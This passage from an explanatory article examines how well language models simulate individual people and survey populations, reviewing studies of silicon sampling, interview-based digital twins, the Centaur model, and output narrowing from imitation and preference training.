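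An agent that remembered the whole run could pass all ten bollards on the same side, if it avoided the problems above. But it would start the next run with an empty history and might ride like the other cyclist. To resemble the same person in every run, the agent needs an input that identifies the person or their type, or a memory that carries over from earlier runs.

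## Whether language models can be made to act like particular people

Developers first **pretrain** a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents, which amounts to behavioral cloning of a vast number of authors. The model rarely receives an author's identity as a separate input, but it gets clues about the author from what they have already written in the document, sometimes thousands of words. It is therefore a history-conditioned policy, trained on far more demonstrators than any robot or chess dataset contains.

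In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas treats documents as the work of authors drawn from a population, each with their own beliefs and desires. The model starts with no particular author, and each word narrows down who could be writing. Suppose 10% of the recipes on a website are British and the rest American, and "courgette" appears in 20% of the British recipes and 0.1% of the American ones. A recipe that contains the word has about a 96% chance of being British, so a good predictor should predict grams rather than cups.

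The model can do this without settling on one author. Murray Shanahan and colleagues' *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. Suppose the chatbot's answers leave only a mug, a bowl and a kettle. When the user gives up, the chatbot names the mug. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name the kettle instead. A person who had chosen the mug would name it every time. A model that writes private notes before replying could record an object in them. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game, meant to show students that a chatbot doesn't look up a stored answer.

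A single conversation can still be as consistent as a run by an exact clone with full memory. The lack of commitment shows only when somebody replays part of a conversation, or asks a simulated person each question in a new conversation, so that only the description in the prompt connects the answers.

### Right averages and wrong people

In **silicon sampling**, researchers describe a survey respondent in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person, and compare its answers with a real survey. The answers can match the survey at one level and not at another. Suppose four people rate, from 0 to 10, how much they would like to live in a city and in the countryside. Each pair of numbers gives the city first.

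| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Averages | Standard deviations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9, 1 | 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 1, 9 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | −1 |
| Simulation A | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | Undefined |
| Simulation B | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | +1 |

Both simulations match the real averages, but no simulated respondent in either one answers like a real person. Simulation A averages two common answers. Simulation B gives each answer as often as people do, but in combinations that no real person gives.

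Real simulations don't always get even the averages right. The polling firm Verasight found that language models could come within four percentage points of the overall results on frequently asked political questions, but Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, say that these totals concealed many errors for subgroups. (Verasight runs a panel of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in the result.)

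Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two small open models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, using 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. When the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year, one model's country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03 across questions. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, but further details about the respondent did not consistently help. An average of neighboring countries' real results was more accurate than any simulation. Within each country, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the people they were supposed to represent. Larger models may do better, but the result shows how a correct country average can come from an assumption about the country.

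When language models answer surveys in place of people, their answers usually vary too little. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, tested 15 models against seven surveys and found that they markedly tended to reduce real variety to a few simplified types. Conventional statistical models can have the same problem. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), ordinary supervised predictors matched the average answers almost exactly but greatly compressed the spread, because they output the expected answer for people with given characteristics, as a regression policy does. Some language models kept more of the spread but predicted individuals less well, and part of their extra variation was error.

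A model can match how often people give each answer to a survey question without matching how their answers to different questions are related. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, simulated ten demographic groups answering 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Fine-tuning a model on posts written by members of each group matched the answers to individual questions better than describing the group in a prompt. Prompting was slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions, but neither method came close to the human pattern. These correlations compare group averages, so they don't show whether any one simulated person is coherent.

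Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, from a sample of 263 who had answered 68 questions about work. They scored the simulated answers on six properties, including distributions and correlations. The best language model scored 0.81. A statistical model fitted to other respondents, without a language model, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same people scored 0.89. A simple classifier could almost perfectly separate each language model's simulated respondents from the real ones.

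In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. The Lithuanian results give this some support, since the models reproduced the direction of the human relationships. But the models also produced statistically significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data showed none, so even a pilot study could lead a researcher to pursue an effect that doesn't exist.

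### Two-hour interviews and digital twins

A simulation of a particular person, often called a **digital twin**, needs more information than a demographic profile. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised with newer models. An automated interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers put each participant's material in a language model's prompt, leaving out the questions to be predicted, and counted how often the model gave the participant's answer to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

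*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who had each answered about 500 questions on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), digital twins built from this dataset were about 72% accurate in an initial test, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency when they answered again. Peng and colleagues invited the participants back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a particular article, and 1,784 took part.

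They measured accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the length of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers on each outcome, which shows whether people who give higher answers tend to have twins that do too.

| Information about the person | Park and colleagues: same answer | Peng and colleagues: accuracy | Peng and colleagues: correlation |
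|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Surveys, plus interviews in Park and colleagues' study | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | Not measured | Not measured |

In Park and colleagues' study, detailed information about the participants closed about 65% of the gap between the demographic simulation's accuracy and the participants' own consistency. In the new twin studies, 500 answers per person improved accuracy over demographics by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. An accuracy of 0.748 is also less impressive than it sounds, because random answers scored 0.629.

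The correlation improved more than the accuracy did. Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of two people of similar demographics who answer 2 and 4. If their demographic twins both answer 3, each twin is off by one point. If their full twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but the twins are in the right order. A company could use such twins to find which customers are most interested in a product, although a correlation of 0.2 is weak even for ranking customers.

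The two studies used different models, but this probably doesn't explain most of the difference in their results. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got an average correlation above 0.232. The relevance of the information to the questions seems to matter more. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, yet a transcript still contained the answer to about one question in ten and clues to the answer for about four in ten.

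The results of the economic games support the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error in predicting people's choices was 0.27 when it was given their demographics and 0.29 when it was given their interviews and surveys. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The games used the same people and model as the survey test, but two hours of conversation about someone's life revealed little about how they would divide money with a stranger.

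Rich information also made the simulated group more realistic, though not fully. With demographics alone, the standard deviation of the simulated survey answers was 70% of the human figure, and interviews and surveys raised it to 87%. The average strength of the correlation between two questions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, compared with 0.12 among the participants. Simulations given only demographics had combined views more predictably than real people do, because so many of their answers followed from the same few facts, such as the person's politics.

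Another check is whether a twin resembles its person more than it resembles the model with no personal information. Peng and colleagues' twins failed this check, because their answers differed from the generic model's by 17.5% of the scale on average and from their own person's by 25.2%. Park and colleagues' demographic simulations also failed, but their simulations given interviews and surveys matched the person on 73% of answers and the generic model on 64%. A low average error doesn't show that a twin passes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models had low errors on personality questionnaires while staying close to what people in general would answer.

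### Centaur and its critics

Centaur, the language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, uses information that is closer to a demonstration, because its prompt contains the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it by fine-tuning a Llama model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data.

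One of these experiments is the two-step task. The participant chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to a different second choice. That second choice may earn a reward. Some people plan using the odds of where each option leads, while others repeat whatever was last rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on this task is 0.51, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.60. Guessing between two options would score 0.69, but this is a weak baseline because it ignores even how people behave on average.

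When Centaur made all the choices, its runs formed the same two clusters as people's, with a similar number in between. A policy that averaged the participants would have produced only runs between the clusters. The result shows that Centaur can reproduce a mixture of types, but not that it can act like a specific person. When Peng and colleagues based their digital twins on Centaur, it did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur was built on a weaker model or because the study's questions differed from its training data.

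The critics mostly object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s)* notes that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. Someone who only wants to copy behavior can accept these limits as long as conditions stay the same. If the rules of the task change, a model of how a person plans could still predict the new choice, but a model of past choices may have no similar examples to predict from.

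### Narrowing through imitation

The narrow spread of simulated answers might seem to be a built-in flaw of imitation. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that it isn't. They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, which is the sum of the squared answer shares. If people split evenly between two answers, the probability is 0.5. If a model splits 90 to 10, it is 0.82, which is 1.64 times as high. They prove that

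|model's matching probability − people's matching probability| ≤ √KL

where KL measures how far the model's distribution is from people's. If KL is 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that fits people's answers well enough therefore can't be much too uniform or much too varied. With limited data, it can err in either direction.

They tested this with four small models already tuned to follow instructions. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 human answers brought all four within 10% of the human level, although one model became more uniform at first. However, the measure treats each question separately, so Simulation B would pass it.

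Copying a narrow source has a different effect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released every stage of training. After pretraining, the "Think" version learned from examples written by two other language models, and the "Instruct" version then learned from a broader mix. Both went through **preference training**, which uses pairs of responses with one marked as better, and then reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning among 16 responses to the same prompt, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

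| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety through imitation, but it imitated two models rather than a large population of people. The Instruct version started from the narrowed Think model and regained some variety from its broader examples, then lost much of it in preference training. Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. In creative writing, the final versions' stories varied far less than the pretrained model's, yet an automated judge preferred them more than 97% of the time.

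### Why preference training favors the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the people who rate responses. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to call the more typical one more helpful. They measured typicality by the log-probability that a pretrained model gave the text. If α is the weight of typicality in the ratings, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the ideal result of preference training is

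π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ · exp(r(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where π₀ is the pretrained model and r(y) is the true quality of response y. When several responses are equally good, this is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α, the strength of raters' bias towards typical text, at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Suppose a pretrained model tells one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α is 0.57 and β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the pretrained model, is 0.1, training raises both probabilities to the power γ = 6.7 and rescales them to add up to 100%. The more common joke then rises to 94%. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because the training optimizes for this narrower distribution. The estimates show that the bias exists, but not how much of any particular chatbot's narrowness it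 explains.

The model can still produce the less common jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 by asking for five responses with their probabilities instead of one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) similarly found that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the even distribution correctly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem alone, but they tested switching off the model's written reasoning, not asking for several answers.

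Models from different companies may also resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of responses and the weaver in 13.6%, and there were many rarer images. In responses from 43 models shared by the original researchers, the river appeared in 90.2% and the weaver in 3.3%.

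So the heavy reliance on one image held up, but the two clusters did not. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither study collected metaphors from people, who may also favor river metaphors, so it is unknown how much of this similarity the models learned from human writing and how much later training added.

Restoring variety would not by itself make a model resemble anyone in particular. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions it would be tested on. Given only a new person's demographics, it matched 62.2% of their answers, barely more than the 60.4% matched by a stronger model that was prompted without this training. Given the person's interview and survey answers as well, it matched 75.2%. Training on a thousand other people taught the model how answers are distributed, but predicting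 one person's answers more accurately still required information about that person.
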